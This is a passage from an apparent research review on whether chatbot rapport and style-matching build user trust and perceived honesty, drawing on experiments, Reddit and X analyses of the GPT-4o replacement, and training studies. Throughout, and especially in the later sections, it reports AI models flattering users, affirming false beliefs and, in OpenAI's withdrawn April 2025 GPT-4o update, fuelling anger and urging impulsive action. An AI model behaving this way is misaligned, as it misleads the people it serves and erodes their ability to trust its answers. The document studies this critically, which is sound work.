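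On 16 of 22 measures, Study Bot's ratings fell significantly further behind those of people's own companions in the second week, but the gap had narrowed to roughly its original size by the fourth. For example, on a measure of how well user and chatbot coordinated, Study Bot was 0.20 points behind in the first week, 0.89 in the second, 0.43 in the third and 0.12 in the fourth.

Hwang and colleagues predict that people would rate Study Bot and their own companions equally after a few more conversations. But they based this on a U-shaped curve fitted to four weeks of data, and such a curve keeps rising after its lowest point regardless of how people's ratings would actually change.

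The study gives some support to another part of the theory, proposition 10. People who thought highly of their own companion also tended to think highly of Study Bot. Their goodwill may have spread from one chatbot to the other, but the pattern could also arise because some people give high ratings to everything.

### Trust in a recipe assistant

*Persuasion at First Sight?* (Ischen, Araujo and colleagues, 2024), the study with a full trust questionnaire, found no growth in trust. For three weeks, 242 people in the Netherlands used a virtual assistant that suggested a recipe every weekday. At the end of each week, they rated the assistant on eleven statements about whether it was competent, put their interests first and gave unbiased recommendations. The scale therefore covered both performance trust and moral trust.

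Average trust was 4.76 out of 7 after the first week, 4.74 after the second and 4.81 after the third. People who used the assistant more in one week didn't trust it more the next. The assistant also became more personalised, asking about calories on day 5 and cooking time on day 10 and using the answers from then on.

Trust averaged 4.8 on a seven-point scale, so the questionnaire's upper limit doesn't explain why it stayed nearly constant. But trust might have grown in the first week, before anyone measured it. In the numerical illustration, rapport with the converging chatbot rises by 54 points over the first five encounters and by only 23 over the next ten. Even that smaller rise would equal about 1.4 points on the trust scale, whereas measured trust changed by 0.05. The illustration's figures are invented, so trust may level off sooner than they suggest.

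Other features of the experiment could also hide growth in trust. Almost everyone used the assistant nearly every day, so there was little difference between heavy and light users to analyse. On the days when people rated their trust, the assistant had also recommended a brand of lemonade, which may have made it look less impartial. People also answered the eleven statements so consistently that the scale can't really separate belief in the assistant's honesty from trust in its recipes.

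Ischen and colleagues found that trust carried over from week to week, in that someone whose trust was above their own usual level at the end of one week tended to be above it at the end of the next. But the fourth premise also requires trust to grow, and a user who starts out mildly trusting may stay that way.

Trust did build up in *GROW* (2026), which studied an AI coach that helped students work towards their goals. The students' trust depended less on warmth in individual replies than on whether the coach was attentive and consistent. Those who lost trust in it complained that it was robotic, shallow or inattentive, rather than uncaring. They seem to have judged the coach on its track record. Recipes, the subject of *Persuasion at First Sight?*, are easy to judge, so users can learn most of what they need to know about a recipe assistant within a week. A student needs longer to find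 out whether a coach will keep her goals in mind. Memory presumably matters more here than it did in the experiments on closeness, because a coach that forgets a student's goals can't help her work towards them.

### Which explanations fit

Dropout explains little of the growth in trust in these studies. Akbulut and colleagues lost just under 10 per cent of the people who started, but analysed only those who finished, so they compared the same people on day one and day five. Average trust could rise only if some of those people changed their minds. Ischen and colleagues went from 402 people to 246, but the people they left out had reported about the same trust as those they kept. In the three-week study by Ibrahim and colleagues, about 16 per cent of the chatbot users missed at least one session. The researchers' method includes data from people who leave, but its results can be wrong if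 people leave for reasons that the data don't reflect.

Dropout cannot explain the whole recovery in the coordination score in *How AI Companionship Develops*, even though its sample shrank from 110 to 84. Only 11 people left between the low point in week two and the recovery in week four. To produce the whole recovery, they would have had to rate Study Bot more than six points below everyone else, which is impossible on a seven-point scale.

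The participants were all paid, so they had a reason to keep using a chatbot they didn't much like. Ordinary users don't have that reason, so dropout is a much better explanation of why people who have used a chatbot for a year say they trust it.

Mere exposure could explain why people felt closer over time to a chatbot that knew nothing about them, and why the cold chatbots grew more appealing. It fits less well with the five-day experiment, where ratings of closeness, competence and usefulness rose but ratings of how appropriate the chatbot's replies were stayed flat. If familiarity had made people like everything about the chatbot more, appropriateness should probably have risen too. People may instead have rated the chatbot as more competent and useful because they had five days to find out that its advice was good.

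A chatbot's track record may look worse to users over time. In the four-week experiment, people who discussed their wellbeing found the chatbot less and less helpful compared with those who debated policy, and ended up in slightly worse emotional health. If the advice wasn't helping them much, it was reasonable for their opinion of it to fall.

None of these researchers measured how much effort the replies took to read, so the role of ease of processing is difficult to assess. It could explain why the cold chatbots became more appealing, since people had time to get used to their formal style. It might also explain part of any benefit from convergence, because a reply in the user's own vocabulary is easier to read. To separate the effects of ease of processing and convergence, researchers could compare a chatbot that matches the user's style with one that is just as easy to read but keeps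 its own style.

The strongest support for the cumulative-convergence account would be faster growth in trust with a chatbot that matches the user. No study has found this, but none seems to have looked for it over several weeks. Studies do show that closeness and the feeling of being understood can both increase with a chatbot that starts from scratch every day, so convergence isn't necessary for them to grow.

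### The replacement of GPT-4o

The account also predicts that rapport should fall if a familiar chatbot's style suddenly changes. OpenAI provided a rough test on 7 August 2025, when it made GPT-5 the default model in ChatGPT and removed GPT-4o for most users. Willison (2025), in *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers*, wrote the next day that the loss of GPT-4o was the biggest complaint in a Reddit discussion with OpenAI's staff. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) reports that users described GPT-4o's successors as "cold" and "robotic". *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) recounts that some also complained that GPT-5 had forgotten their rapport and couldn't follow the private language they had developed with GPT-4o. Of these complaints, the one about private language comes closest to describing convergence that has built up over many conversations.

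Rahimzadeh, Zhauniarovich and Zannettou (2026), in *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement*, compared Reddit posts from before and after 35 model releases. After GPT-5 came out, the share of negative posts about OpenAI's models rose by 10.3 percentage points, and the share of positive posts fell by 3.5. People don't always react this way to a new model. After Anthropic released Claude 4, the share of negative posts about its models fell by 10.5 points, and the share of positive posts rose by 5.3.

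Opinion partly recovered with GPT-5.1, when negative posts fell by 4.3 points and positive ones rose by 3.1. Posts about trust and reliability also became less common. That may not mean users trusted ChatGPT more, because people often bring up trust when they feel let down. The posts also don't come from a fixed group of users, so they can't show whether any individual user's trust fell and then recovered.

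In *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, Lai (2026) analysed 1,482 #Keep4o posts on X from nine days in August 2025. About 27 per cent expressed attachment to GPT-4o, often as a friend or companion, and 13 per cent described relying on it for work or other practical purposes. One user wrote, "I don't care if your new model is smarter." The posts came from only 381 accounts, and people who use that hashtag have already decided they want the old model back.

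Users were upset about other things as well as the change of style. In many of the posts that Lai analysed, they objected to losing the choice of model, and some found GPT-5 less creative and less reliable. Those complaints about quality were justified at least on the first day. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, admitted in an update reproduced by Willison (2025) that the system for choosing which model answers had broken, and that GPT-5 had "seemed way dumber" as a result. The track-record explanation predicts that trust will fall after worse answers. The comments collected in *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) are similarly mixed, with one user mourning a companion and another complaining that the new version contradicted itself.

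A warmer style can also provoke a backlash. In April 2025, an update made GPT-4o flatter people so much that many called it unusable, and OpenAI withdrew it after a week. Users seem to have grown used to a certain level of warmth and to have disliked sudden changes in either direction. That fits the theory's idea of a preferred level of convergence, but it also fits a simple dislike of change.

It is also unclear whether users were judging the trustworthiness of OpenAI or of its models. Goldman (2025), in *GPT-5’s model router ignited a user backlash against OpenAI*, called the launch "a product and trust crisis", but a user could lose faith in OpenAI without thinking less of GPT-4o, whose replies hadn't changed. OpenAI gave paying users access to GPT-4o again within days, and some of them thanked the company. Others blamed the company but neither model. In one post in Lai's collection, a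 user asked people not to hate GPT-5, because OpenAI's greed wasn't the model's fault.

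## Whether rapport makes a chatbot seem honest

Someone can feel close to a chatbot and still doubt what it tells them. The fifth premise of the cumulative-convergence account is that rapport nevertheless tends to become trust, including a belief that the chatbot is honest. In the experiments on repeated use, closeness and attachment sometimes grew over days or weeks, but the experiments can't settle whether the premise is true because researchers hardly ever asked participants if they thought the chatbot was telling them the truth.

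### Honesty and what resembles it

A user perceives a chatbot as honest if she believes it says what its evidence supports and doesn't mislead her. She can be wrong about this, just as people often misjudge each other, for example by trusting a swindler or doubting a nervous witness who is telling the truth.

Honesty is also different from accuracy. A friend who believes the last train leaves at eleven and tells you so is honest, even if it leaves at half past ten. Honesty doesn't require warmth either. If a driving examiner says flatly that you nearly hit a cyclist, you probably won't doubt that he means it.

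Warmth can even make an adviser seem less objective. When a mother praises her son's first novel, he can believe she means it and still think she is too biased to be much use as a critic.

General trust is broader than any of these. A client may trust a lawyer to win her case while suspecting that he would lie to a jury.

### What trust questionnaires measure

Several of the relevant experiments use the Multi-Dimensional Measure of Trust, a questionnaire in which people rate how well certain words describe a person or machine. Malle and Ullman explain in *Measuring Human-Robot Trust with the MDMT (Multi-Dimensional Measure of Trust)* (2023) that they wanted a short, intuitive scale that would work for humans, robots, AI and even animals.

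The questionnaire separates performance trust from moral trust. In the first version, which HRI Scale Database's *Multidimensional Measure of Trust (MDMT)* (2024) reproduces, performance trust means seeing something as reliable and capable, and moral trust means seeing it as ethical and sincere. Sincerity is measured with the words "sincere", "genuine", "candid" and "authentic", which together come fairly close to perceived honesty.

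*Tactile interaction with social robots influences attitudes and behaviour* (2024) lists the twenty words in the second version. Three of the sincerity words are now grouped with "transparent", and moral trust has a new group for benevolence, with words such as "kind" and "considerate". Four of the twelve moral-trust words are now about kindness. If a friendlier style raised a chatbot's ratings on those four words by 1.5 points and left the other eight unchanged, its average moral-trust rating would rise by half a point, even though nobody thought it was more truthful.

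Researchers could avoid this problem by reporting the groups separately. Ullman and Malle's *Measuring Gains and Losses in Human-Robot Trust* tested with 798 people whether the four kinds of trust in the questionnaire's first version can rise and fall independently, and the results support treating them as distinct. But *Towards a Participatory and Social Justice-Oriented Measure of Human-Robot Trust* (2024) objects that the questionnaire's developers validated it with written descriptions of what a robot did, so it may work less well for people who have dealt with one.

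Other researchers ask a single question about how objective the chatbot seemed. This is quick, but one person may take "objective" to mean balanced and another, unemotional. The question also misses cases like the novelist's mother, who is sincere but not objective.

Few of these experiments included direct questions about honesty. Brandt and Wang did ask about it, but only as part of their trust score. Most of the evidence on the fifth premise is therefore about things that resemble perceived honesty.

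### Chatbots that take the user's side

Some of the largest experiments on moral trust varied whether a chatbot agreed with the user. Cheng, Lee and colleagues reported two experiments with 1,604 people in total in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, a preprint from October 2025. The version published under the same title in *Science* in March 2026 added a third experiment, bringing the total to 2,405 people, all in the United States.

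In the experiment closest to ordinary use, 800 people recalled a real quarrel, such as one over leaving somebody out of a party, and discussed it with a chatbot for eight turns. Half used a chatbot instructed to treat their behaviour as reasonable and justified, and the rest used one instructed to treat it as unreasonable and unjustified. Both chatbots were also instructed to be polite and empathic, so they differed mainly in their verdict.

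People trusted the affirming version more than the critical one. On a scale from 0 to 7, the affirming version scored 0.43 points higher on performance trust and 0.45 points higher on moral trust. The critical version scored a little over 5 on both. People were also more willing to use the affirming version again.

Affirmation raised moral trust and performance trust almost equally. Moral trust should have risen more if affirmation had mainly made the chatbot seem more honest, so the results suggest that people formed a better opinion of it overall. Psychologists call this a halo effect, in which a good impression of one quality improves judgements of others. The halo effect is the best reason to expect rapport to make a chatbot seem honest, because a user who likes the chatbot may credit it with virtues she hasn't seen.

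The experiment added in 2026 makes it less likely that people simply gave similar ratings to everything. The researchers showed 801 people a reply to an imagined dilemma, telling some that a human had written it and others that it came from an AI. Affirmation again raised both kinds of trust equally, by 0.68 points. But believing that the writer was human raised moral trust by 1.09 points and performance trust by only 0.56, so people could evidently distinguish between the two.

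There is also a more rational explanation than a halo effect. Someone sure she was right in a quarrel will think a chatbot that agrees with her is correct. That gives her some reason to consider it competent and fair, whether or not she likes it.

The experiments also don't show how much of the difference came from affirmation raising trust and how much from criticism lowering it, because they had no neutral version. Cheng and colleagues left one out because they found that people often took neutral replies as mild approval. A chatbot that finds fault with someone for eight turns may lose trust that a more balanced one would have kept.

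The critical version was also not necessarily more honest. The researchers had told each version which verdict to give before the user described what had happened. If she had behaved well, the affirming version would have been right by luck. The experiment therefore compares agreement with disagreement, and doesn't show whether people can recognise a chatbot that weighs the evidence.

### Whether agreement looks biased

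Stanford's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice* (2026) reports that participants described affirming and critical chatbots as objective at the same rate, and concludes that participants couldn't tell when a chatbot was overly agreeable.

That conclusion is stronger than the published evidence. Cheng and colleagues found that people mentioned objectivity or fairness when writing about their experience in 7 per cent of cases with the affirming version and 8 per cent with the critical one. Most people didn't mention either quality, so we don't know what they would have said if asked. The main text of the *Science* article doesn't give average objectivity ratings for the two kinds of reply.

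Even identical objectivity ratings wouldn't show that people had missed the bias. A chatbot told to find the user at fault is as one-sided as one told to defend her, so people who rated them equally may have been right.

Still, some people took agreement for honesty. Participants praised the affirming chatbot for its "honest assessment" and for guidance "free from bias". In the experiment with human and AI labels, affirmation had a stronger effect on people who considered the adviser objective, making them surer that they were in the right. But the researchers didn't control who saw the adviser as objective, so people who already felt sure of themselves may have been more inclined to see it that way.

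### Adding a friendly tone

These results concern agreement, but the fifth premise is about rapport. The remaining experiment by Cheng and colleagues varied both agreement and friendliness. Each of its 804 participants read one of four dilemmas and imagined it was their own. In one, a man told his family at Christmas that his wife was six weeks pregnant, and the news reached his brother's wife, who had miscarried three weeks earlier. Participants then read an AI reply that either sided with them or didn't, written in either a plain, machine-like style or the style of a close friend.

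The results are easy to misread. Affirmation raised moral trust by 0.61 points and performance trust by 0.47, but these figures apply only to the plain style. The statistical model also includes a term for the combination of affirmation and friendliness. For moral trust, with the plain, critical reply as the starting point, it is

change in moral trust = 0.61A + 0.41F − 0.63AF,

where A is 1 if the reply affirms the user and 0 if it doesn't, and F is 1 if the style is friendly and 0 if it is plain. A plain, affirming reply therefore scored 0.61 points higher than a plain, critical one. A friendly, critical reply scored 0.41 points higher, and a reply that was both friendly and affirming scored 0.39 points higher.

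When the style was friendly, affirmation added almost nothing to moral trust (0.61 − 0.63 = −0.02). Averaged over both styles, affirmation raised moral trust by 0.29 points. The *Science* article gives −0.57 for the combined term, but the preprint's table lists −0.63 for moral trust and −0.57 for people's willingness to use the chatbot again. The conclusion is the same with either figure.

One explanation is that friendliness and affirmation each show the user that the chatbot is on his side, so one is enough. Another is that the two together look like flattery, in which case friendliness should make an affirming reply seem less trustworthy. The friendly version did score 0.22 points lower than the plain one, but the margin of error for a comparison of this kind is nearly 0.4, so the difference could easily be chance.

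The 0.41-point gain in moral trust from friendly criticism may be the most relevant result for the fifth premise, because it came from a friendly tone without agreement. Performance trust rose by only 0.16 points, which wasn't significant. Friendliness, unlike affirmation, may therefore affect moral trust in particular.

But the experiment's measure of moral trust averaged scores for six words, including "considerate" and "has goodwill" as well as "truthful" and "genuine", so a friendly critic could score higher just for being kinder. In the pregnancy dilemma, the plain critic was quite harsh, and suggested that the man's insensitivity was part of why his sister-in-law wasn't close to his family. The friendly critic assured him he would handle things better next time. It also opened by saying that it was important "to be honest with you, as a friend would", which may have made it seem honest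 regardless of its tone. Separate results for "truthful" would help distinguish these possibilities, but the researchers reported only the average.

### When praise makes agreement look false

Sun and Wang (2025), in *Be Friendly, Not Friends*, came closer to asking about honesty. In their experiment, 224 Americans talked about driverless cars with a chatbot for about six minutes. One version adopted the user's opinion and supplied arguments for it, while another kept presenting both sides. Each version was either complimentary, with lines such as "That's an excellent point!", or neutral and professional.

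Afterwards, participants rated how much they agreed that the chatbot's replies felt artificial, that its messages seemed insincere, and that it was pretending to please its users. Stronger disagreement meant a higher score for perceived authenticity. Perceived authenticity is slightly different from perceived honesty, since a user can find a chatbot's compliments insincere and still believe its facts, but it does cover the suspicion of insincerity that would stop rapport from leading to trust.

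A chatbot with a neutral tone seemed more authentic when it agreed with the user than when it gave both sides (4.09 versus 3.71 out of 7), but one with a complimentary tone seemed less authentic when it agreed (3.55 versus 4.03). The table compares the effect of agreement in this experiment with its effect on moral trust in the dilemmas.

| Tone | Effect of agreement on moral trust, Cheng and colleagues (scale 0–7) | Effect of agreement on perceived authenticity, Sun and Wang (scale 1–7) |
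|---|---|---|
| Plain or neutral | +0.61 | +0.38 |
| Friendly or complimentary | −0.02 | −0.48 |

In both experiments, agreement helped a chatbot's ratings more when the tone was restrained. The reversal in the second column is less certain. The contrast between the two tones was significant (p = 0.033), but each effect alone is small compared with its margin of error of more than half a point. The neutral version was also more formal, and people rated the complimentary version as only slightly more complimentary (4.97 against 4.81), so something other than praise may have caused the difference.

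Participants' comments support the idea that praise aroused suspicion. Twenty-six people whose chatbot both praised and agreed with them wrote sceptically about it. One called it "VERY disingenuous" and compared it to a "yes man" whom nobody takes seriously. By contrast, a man whose chatbot agreed with him in a neutral tone thought it did so because he was "making good points", not because of its programming.

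This is a slightly different form of the third premise. The man thought the chatbot agreed with him because his argument was good, whereas the people with the complimentary version thought it would have agreed with anything, so to them it had overaccommodated.

Trust in a chatbot can still rise when people doubt its sincerity. Sun and Wang found that praise made people feel more as if they were talking to someone, and those who felt this also trusted the chatbot more. Agreement made people less irritated and less inclined to look for flaws, and these people were more likely to consider the chatbot reliable and expert. Flattery could therefore increase trust by making a chatbot pleasant, but also reduce it by making the chatbot seem insincere.

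### Warning people about flattery

If trust depended mainly on rapport, warning people that a chatbot flatters its users might do little to reduce their trust as long as they still enjoyed talking to it. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, tested such warnings on 2,610 people. All of them talked to a chatbot about a real quarrel, and the chatbot took their side.

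Some participants saw no label, while others saw a banner above the chat saying that the chatbot was an AI, or that it was an AI and might agree with and validate them even when they were wrong. The strongest banner added that this behavior had been shown to harm people's relationships and wellbeing.

The label that only identified the chatbot as an AI had no detectable effect, which isn't surprising if people already knew that. The two warnings about flattery reduced moral trust by 0.18 and 0.16 standard deviations, and reduced both performance trust and perceived objectivity by 0.11. These effects are small. With a reduction of 0.18, the average person who saw no label trusted the chatbot more than about 57 per cent of those who saw the warning did.

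The warnings' effect on moral trust was small, but sizeable relative to the gain from affirmation. In Cheng and colleagues' live experiment, affirmation raised moral trust by roughly 0.27 standard deviations and performance trust by roughly 0.30, as estimated from the reported margins of error. On that estimate, the warnings removed around 60 per cent of the gain in moral trust but little more than a third of the gain in performance trust. The comparison is rough, because the two experiments had different participants and the second had no critical chatbot. Still, it makes sense that warning people about a chatbot's flattery would affect their opinions of its character more than of its competence.

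The warnings didn't significantly change how much people felt understood, validated and cared for. Moral trust fell while rapport stayed about the same, which is direct evidence against treating them as the same thing. However, the researchers didn't test whether the two changes differed from each other, so rapport may also have fallen slightly.

People also kept a striking amount of trust in the chatbot, given that the banner stayed on the screen throughout and amounted to a warning that the chatbot might not be honest with them. They may have stopped noticing the banner or assumed it applied to other users. They may also have agreed that the chatbot was flattering in general but thought it was right about their quarrel. Ibrahim and colleagues cite a 2010 study by Chan and Sengupta in which flattery still worked on people who recognised it as insincere. The warnings also didn't make people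 noticeably less sure that they had been in the right, or more willing to make amends.

### What users say their trust rests on

Rapport isn't the main reason users give when they explain in their own words why they trust a chatbot. *Trust as a Situated User State in Social LLM-Based Chatbots* (Landerberg, Flatmo and Said, 2026) covers 27 Swedes and Norwegians aged 20 to 30 who used My AI, Snapchat's chatbot, for four weeks in 2024. They answered written surveys with open questions after one week, halfway through and at the end.

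Usefulness mattered a great deal. One man was pleased with a carbonara he had made from the chatbot's instructions. But many people who found it helpful still wouldn't rely on it for complex or scientific information, because it gave no sources. One participant, who called it "she", said he used it only for inspiration because he couldn't verify its answers. He could evidently treat it as a person in conversation without believing it as he might a person.

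Most participants liked the chatbot's friendly manner, but some distrusted the chatbot because of it. One described it as "pretending to be your friend but trying to figure you out". Another said it felt "like a system to stroke one's ego rather than something constructive". Nearly everyone was unsure what happened to their data, and one user complained that the adverts the chatbot kept sending showed that "it's all about earning money".

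In that last complaint, the chatbot's friendliness has an obvious commercial motive. A user may find nothing wrong with the conversation and still conclude that someone else benefits from it.

Over the four weeks, some people found the chatbot more natural to talk to, while others became more critical. This is hard to reconcile with a simple rule that familiarity produces trust. But nobody reported developing a strong bond with it, so the survey provides little evidence about what happens when rapport is high. The participants also came from the researchers' own networks. They were asked about particular topics, including privacy and human-likeness, and may have given those topics more weight than they would have unprompted.

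### From liking to believing

Rapport could make a chatbot seem honest through a halo effect. Users who enjoy talking to it would tend to judge its honesty generously, without considering whether it is sincere. The similar gains in performance trust and moral trust fit this explanation, as does the finding that users kept trusting the chatbot despite a visible warning. But most of those gains came from agreement. Only the friendly critic gained moral trust from its tone alone, and some or all of that gain may reflect how kind users found it rather than how honest.

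The main argument against moving from rapport to perceived honesty is that people learn to discount the opinions of someone who is anxious to please. Job applicants and salespeople can be good company, but we don't usually treat their friendliness as evidence of honesty. A chatbot's eagerness to please makes it seem less honest only when users notice it. The participants who complained about a yes man had received praise as well as agreement, while agreement in a neutral tone seemed sincere.

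Style matching might arouse less suspicion than praise, since few users would accuse a chatbot of flattery because its sentences had become shorter. But a change too slight to arouse suspicion may also be too slight to create much rapport, as the results for Brandt and Wang's adaptive chatbot suggest. The fifth premise holds only if convergence is strong enough to please users without giving them a reason to wonder why the chatbot is trying to please them.

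Repetition could make a chatbot's praise harder to believe. Suppose a student shows a chatbot ten drafts of an essay over a term. If it praises the first one warmly, she may believe it. But if it has praised all ten, she can no longer use its praise to tell which drafts are good. She may be fonder of it by then and still believe its compliments less. The theory also allows for the opposite result, because people with a positive shared history tend to accept overaccommodation as ordinary friendliness.

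These experiments can't show which is more common, because the ones that measured moral trust or authenticity lasted only one conversation. A study could follow users for several months and ask them each week how close they feel to the chatbot and, as a more direct question about honesty, whether they think it would tell them if their work were bad. If rapport makes a chatbot seem honest, people who grow closer to it should become more likely to say yes, even when it agrees with them no more often than before.

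## When matching style turns into agreeing

A chatbot can match a user's writing style and still tell her she is wrong. Suppose someone types, "gonna finish last yrs antibiotics, theyll kill this cold right". They won't, because colds are caused by viruses and antibiotics act on bacteria. Whether the chatbot agrees with her is a separate choice from whether it matches her style.

| | Agrees | Corrects |
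|---|---|---|
| Matches her style | "yeah theyll kill it, finish them off n ull feel better soon" | "nah they wont touch it, colds r a virus. take them back to the pharmacy n get some rest" |
| Keeps its own style | "Yes. Antibiotics are an effective treatment for the common cold, so it is sensible to finish your remaining supply." | "No. Antibiotics act on bacteria, and viruses cause colds. Please return the remaining tablets to a pharmacy." |

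Both replies in the first column are sycophantic, even the formal one, which doesn't match her style. The replies in the first row both converge on her style, so a researcher who measured only style would score them similarly, even though one encourages her to take the tablets.

The two dimensions overlap slightly in practice. Correcting a positive statement usually takes a word like "won't", and researchers count negation when they measure style, so the correction in the first row matches her message a little less well than the agreement does. If she writes "this isn't my fault", the reply "no, it isn't" agrees with her and also copies her negation. Some of the negation matching that Blevins found in ChatGPT could therefore be agreement.

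### Whether agreement counts as convergence

Most research on Communication Accommodation Theory concerns the features in the table, but the theory has always covered more than these. The 1991 catalogue of convergent features includes solidarity and shared opinions, citing a source from 1950, two decades before the theory began. Giles and colleagues also suggested that people can diverge by degrees, from a slightly stronger accent, through open disagreement, to walking out. By the same reasoning, agreeing should be a form of convergence.

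The broad reading, which counts agreement as convergence, would make the cumulative-convergence account too easy to confirm. A chatbot that told everyone they were right, in the same bland prose, would count as converging, and any trust it earned would support the theory. The narrower reading, which counts only matching style, is more useful here and fits how people behave. The French-Canadian shoppers who asked in perfect English for a French-speaking assistant matched someone's language without going along with them.

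In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) define sycophancy broadly, as excessive mirroring. Their examples range from unknowingly copying someone's conversational style to "overt ingratiating behaviors" such as lavish compliments and enthusiastic agreement. The ingratiating kind is closest to what the theory calls overaccommodation, since the speaker adjusts too far in the hope of pleasing.

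Overaccommodation is an imperfect match for sycophancy because it depends on how the recipient perceives the reply, while sycophancy depends on whether the praise is warranted. When nurses used baby talk, it was overaccommodation for the residents who found it demeaning, but hardly for those who found it comforting. Similarly, a user who is delighted to hear that her hopeless business plan is brilliant has received a sycophantic reply but hasn't been overaccommodated. Conversely, if a chatbot explains her tax bill correctly but as though to a child, she may feel patronised even though it hasn't flattered her.

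The two coincide when a user recognizes the flattery, as Sun and Wang's participants did when they complained about a yes man. The theory can therefore help predict when sycophancy will backfire. It is much less useful for understanding sycophancy that works, because it deals with how people get on with each other and not with whether what they say is true.

Agreement isn't always easy to recognise either. Cheng and colleagues give the example of a user who writes, "I think I did something wrong…" and is told that she didn't. They call this social sycophancy, because the chatbot affirms the user even though it contradicts her statement.

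### What training rewards

Chatbots take the user's side far more often than people do. In a chart from the *Science* paper by Cheng and colleagues, reproduced by The Decoder, people approved of what a user had done in 39 per cent of cases, while the eleven models approved in 77 to 94 per cent.

The usual explanation for sycophancy is that the human raters who help train models tend to prefer replies that validate the user. Mrinank Sharma and colleagues made this case early, in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2024). They found sycophancy in five AI assistants and showed that models often abandon a correct answer when a user asks something like "Are you sure?"

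More recent evidence makes the raters' preference look weaker and less uniform. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) examined three collections of human choices between replies. HH-RLHF contains the choices of paid workers whom Anthropic asked which reply was more helpful. Chatbot Arena contains votes by users of a public site. Community Alignment contains choices by people in five countries, gathered to study differences in values. A language model graded how far each reply agreed with the user.

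| Collection | Chosen reply agreed more | Both agreed equally | Chosen reply agreed less |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% |

Excluding ties, the more agreeable reply won about 59 per cent of the time in the first two collections and about 52 per cent in the third.

Preferring agreement is sensible when the user is right, and Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that the preference was often strongest in those cases. In Chatbot Arena, a partial exception, voters favoured the more agreeable reply by 23.4 points when users made an invalid claim about morals or relationships, compared with 14.2 points when they made a valid factual claim. In Community Alignment, people slightly preferred the less agreeable reply to such invalid claims. The preference for agreeable replies evidently depends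 on who is choosing and what they think they are judging.

Ratings could also do harm even when raters reward agreement for good reasons. If most of what users say is true, a model may learn to agree with whatever they say instead of only with what is true. Bhattacharjee and colleagues raise this possibility, but they didn't train a model on the collections to test it.

They ran a training experiment with a language model as the judge, a common substitute for human raters. They chose twenty values, such as empathy and supportiveness, that seemed likely to make a judge favour sycophantic replies, and had Claude write a marking scheme for each. They didn't mention sycophancy in their request, but the scheme for social harmony rewarded replies that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong".

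They then trained copies of a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, some with these schemes and others with schemes that rewarded the opposite values. After 1,000 training steps, the first group agreed inappropriately in 39.9 per cent of replies and the second in 36.9 per cent. The 3-point difference is small, but it was in the same direction for all twenty values and had grown from 0.3 points after ten steps. For twenty values chosen at random, the direction of the difference varied.

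According to the theory, people converge partly to achieve something like social harmony. A developer who asks for a chatbot that builds rapport could get one that avoids correcting users, without intending or specifying that.

### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

The best-documented case in a commercial product is the update to GPT-4o that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains its models on several reward signals at once, such as whether a reply is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The update added a signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, along with changes involving memory and more recent data. OpenAI believes that together these changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been "holding sycophancy in check". The new version flattered people, validated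 their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI's checks before the launch didn't catch this. The standard evaluations looked good, and the small number of users who tried the update liked it, as one would roughly expect if it flattered them. Some expert testers felt that the model was slightly off, but some were more concerned about its tone and style than about sycophancy, and missed the change in substance that came with the new style. The company had researchers working on mirroring and emotional reliance, but hadn't yet made their work part of the checks. It finished releasing the update on 25 April and began restoring the old version three days later.

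OpenAI said in an earlier statement that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT "evolve over time" (quoted in Willison, 2025). A thumbs-up records how a user feels about a reply when it arrives. A student who shows a chatbot ten drafts of an essay might click thumbs-up after every compliment and still hand in a poor essay.

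This is the company's own early assessment, and it doesn't show how much each change contributed. OpenAI says user feedback probably amplified the problem. It says memory made sycophancy worse in some cases but, as far as it knows, not in general.

### Training a model to be warm

OpenAI had changed several things at once, so the episode can't show whether a change of style by itself alters what a model says. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) tested this directly in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*. They had GPT-4o rewrite ChatGPT's replies in 1,617 real conversations to be warmer, then trained five models on the rewritten replies. According to the preprint, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), they instructed GPT-4o to keep every fact unchanged while adding empathy, reassurance, informal language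 and an inclusive "we", as if to a trusted friend.

*Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (Oxford Internet Institute, 2026) compared original models with versions trained to be warm, using the same questions on general knowledge, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine. The warm versions' error rate was 7.4 percentage points higher on average, and 11 points higher when the user also stated a false belief, as in "What is the capital of France? I think the answer is London". The paper gives the example of whether coughing can prevent a heart attack. Most models say this is a hoax, but a warm one might call coughing "an interesting response" and explain how fascinating it is.

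The difference in error rates also depended on the emotion users expressed. The warm versions' error rate was 11.9 points higher than the originals' when users expressed sadness, but only 5.2 points higher when they expressed admiration for the chatbot.

The warm versions had error rates about 7 points higher even when the user had expressed no opinion, and roughly another 4 points higher when the user stated a false belief. Most of the added errors therefore weren't sycophancy in the strict sense. Warmth seems to have made the models less accurate in general and somewhat more inclined to agree.

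The researchers ran several checks to rule out other causes. They trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, concise style, and these cold models were about as accurate as the originals or more accurate. The warm models did as well as the originals on tests of broad knowledge and mathematics, except for the smallest, which scored lower on one test. The warm models also wrote shorter replies, but adjusting for length only reduced the difference in errors from 7.4 points to 7.0. Instructing a model to be warm, without further training, had a weaker and less consistent effect.

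Even so, the training material didn't completely separate style from substance, because the instructions for GPT-4o also included validating the user's feelings. A reply can validate feelings without endorsing beliefs, but a model trained on thousands of validating replies may not keep the two apart. The researchers suspect that human writing contains the same tension, since people often soften the truth to protect a relationship. All five models date from 2024, and newer ones may do better.

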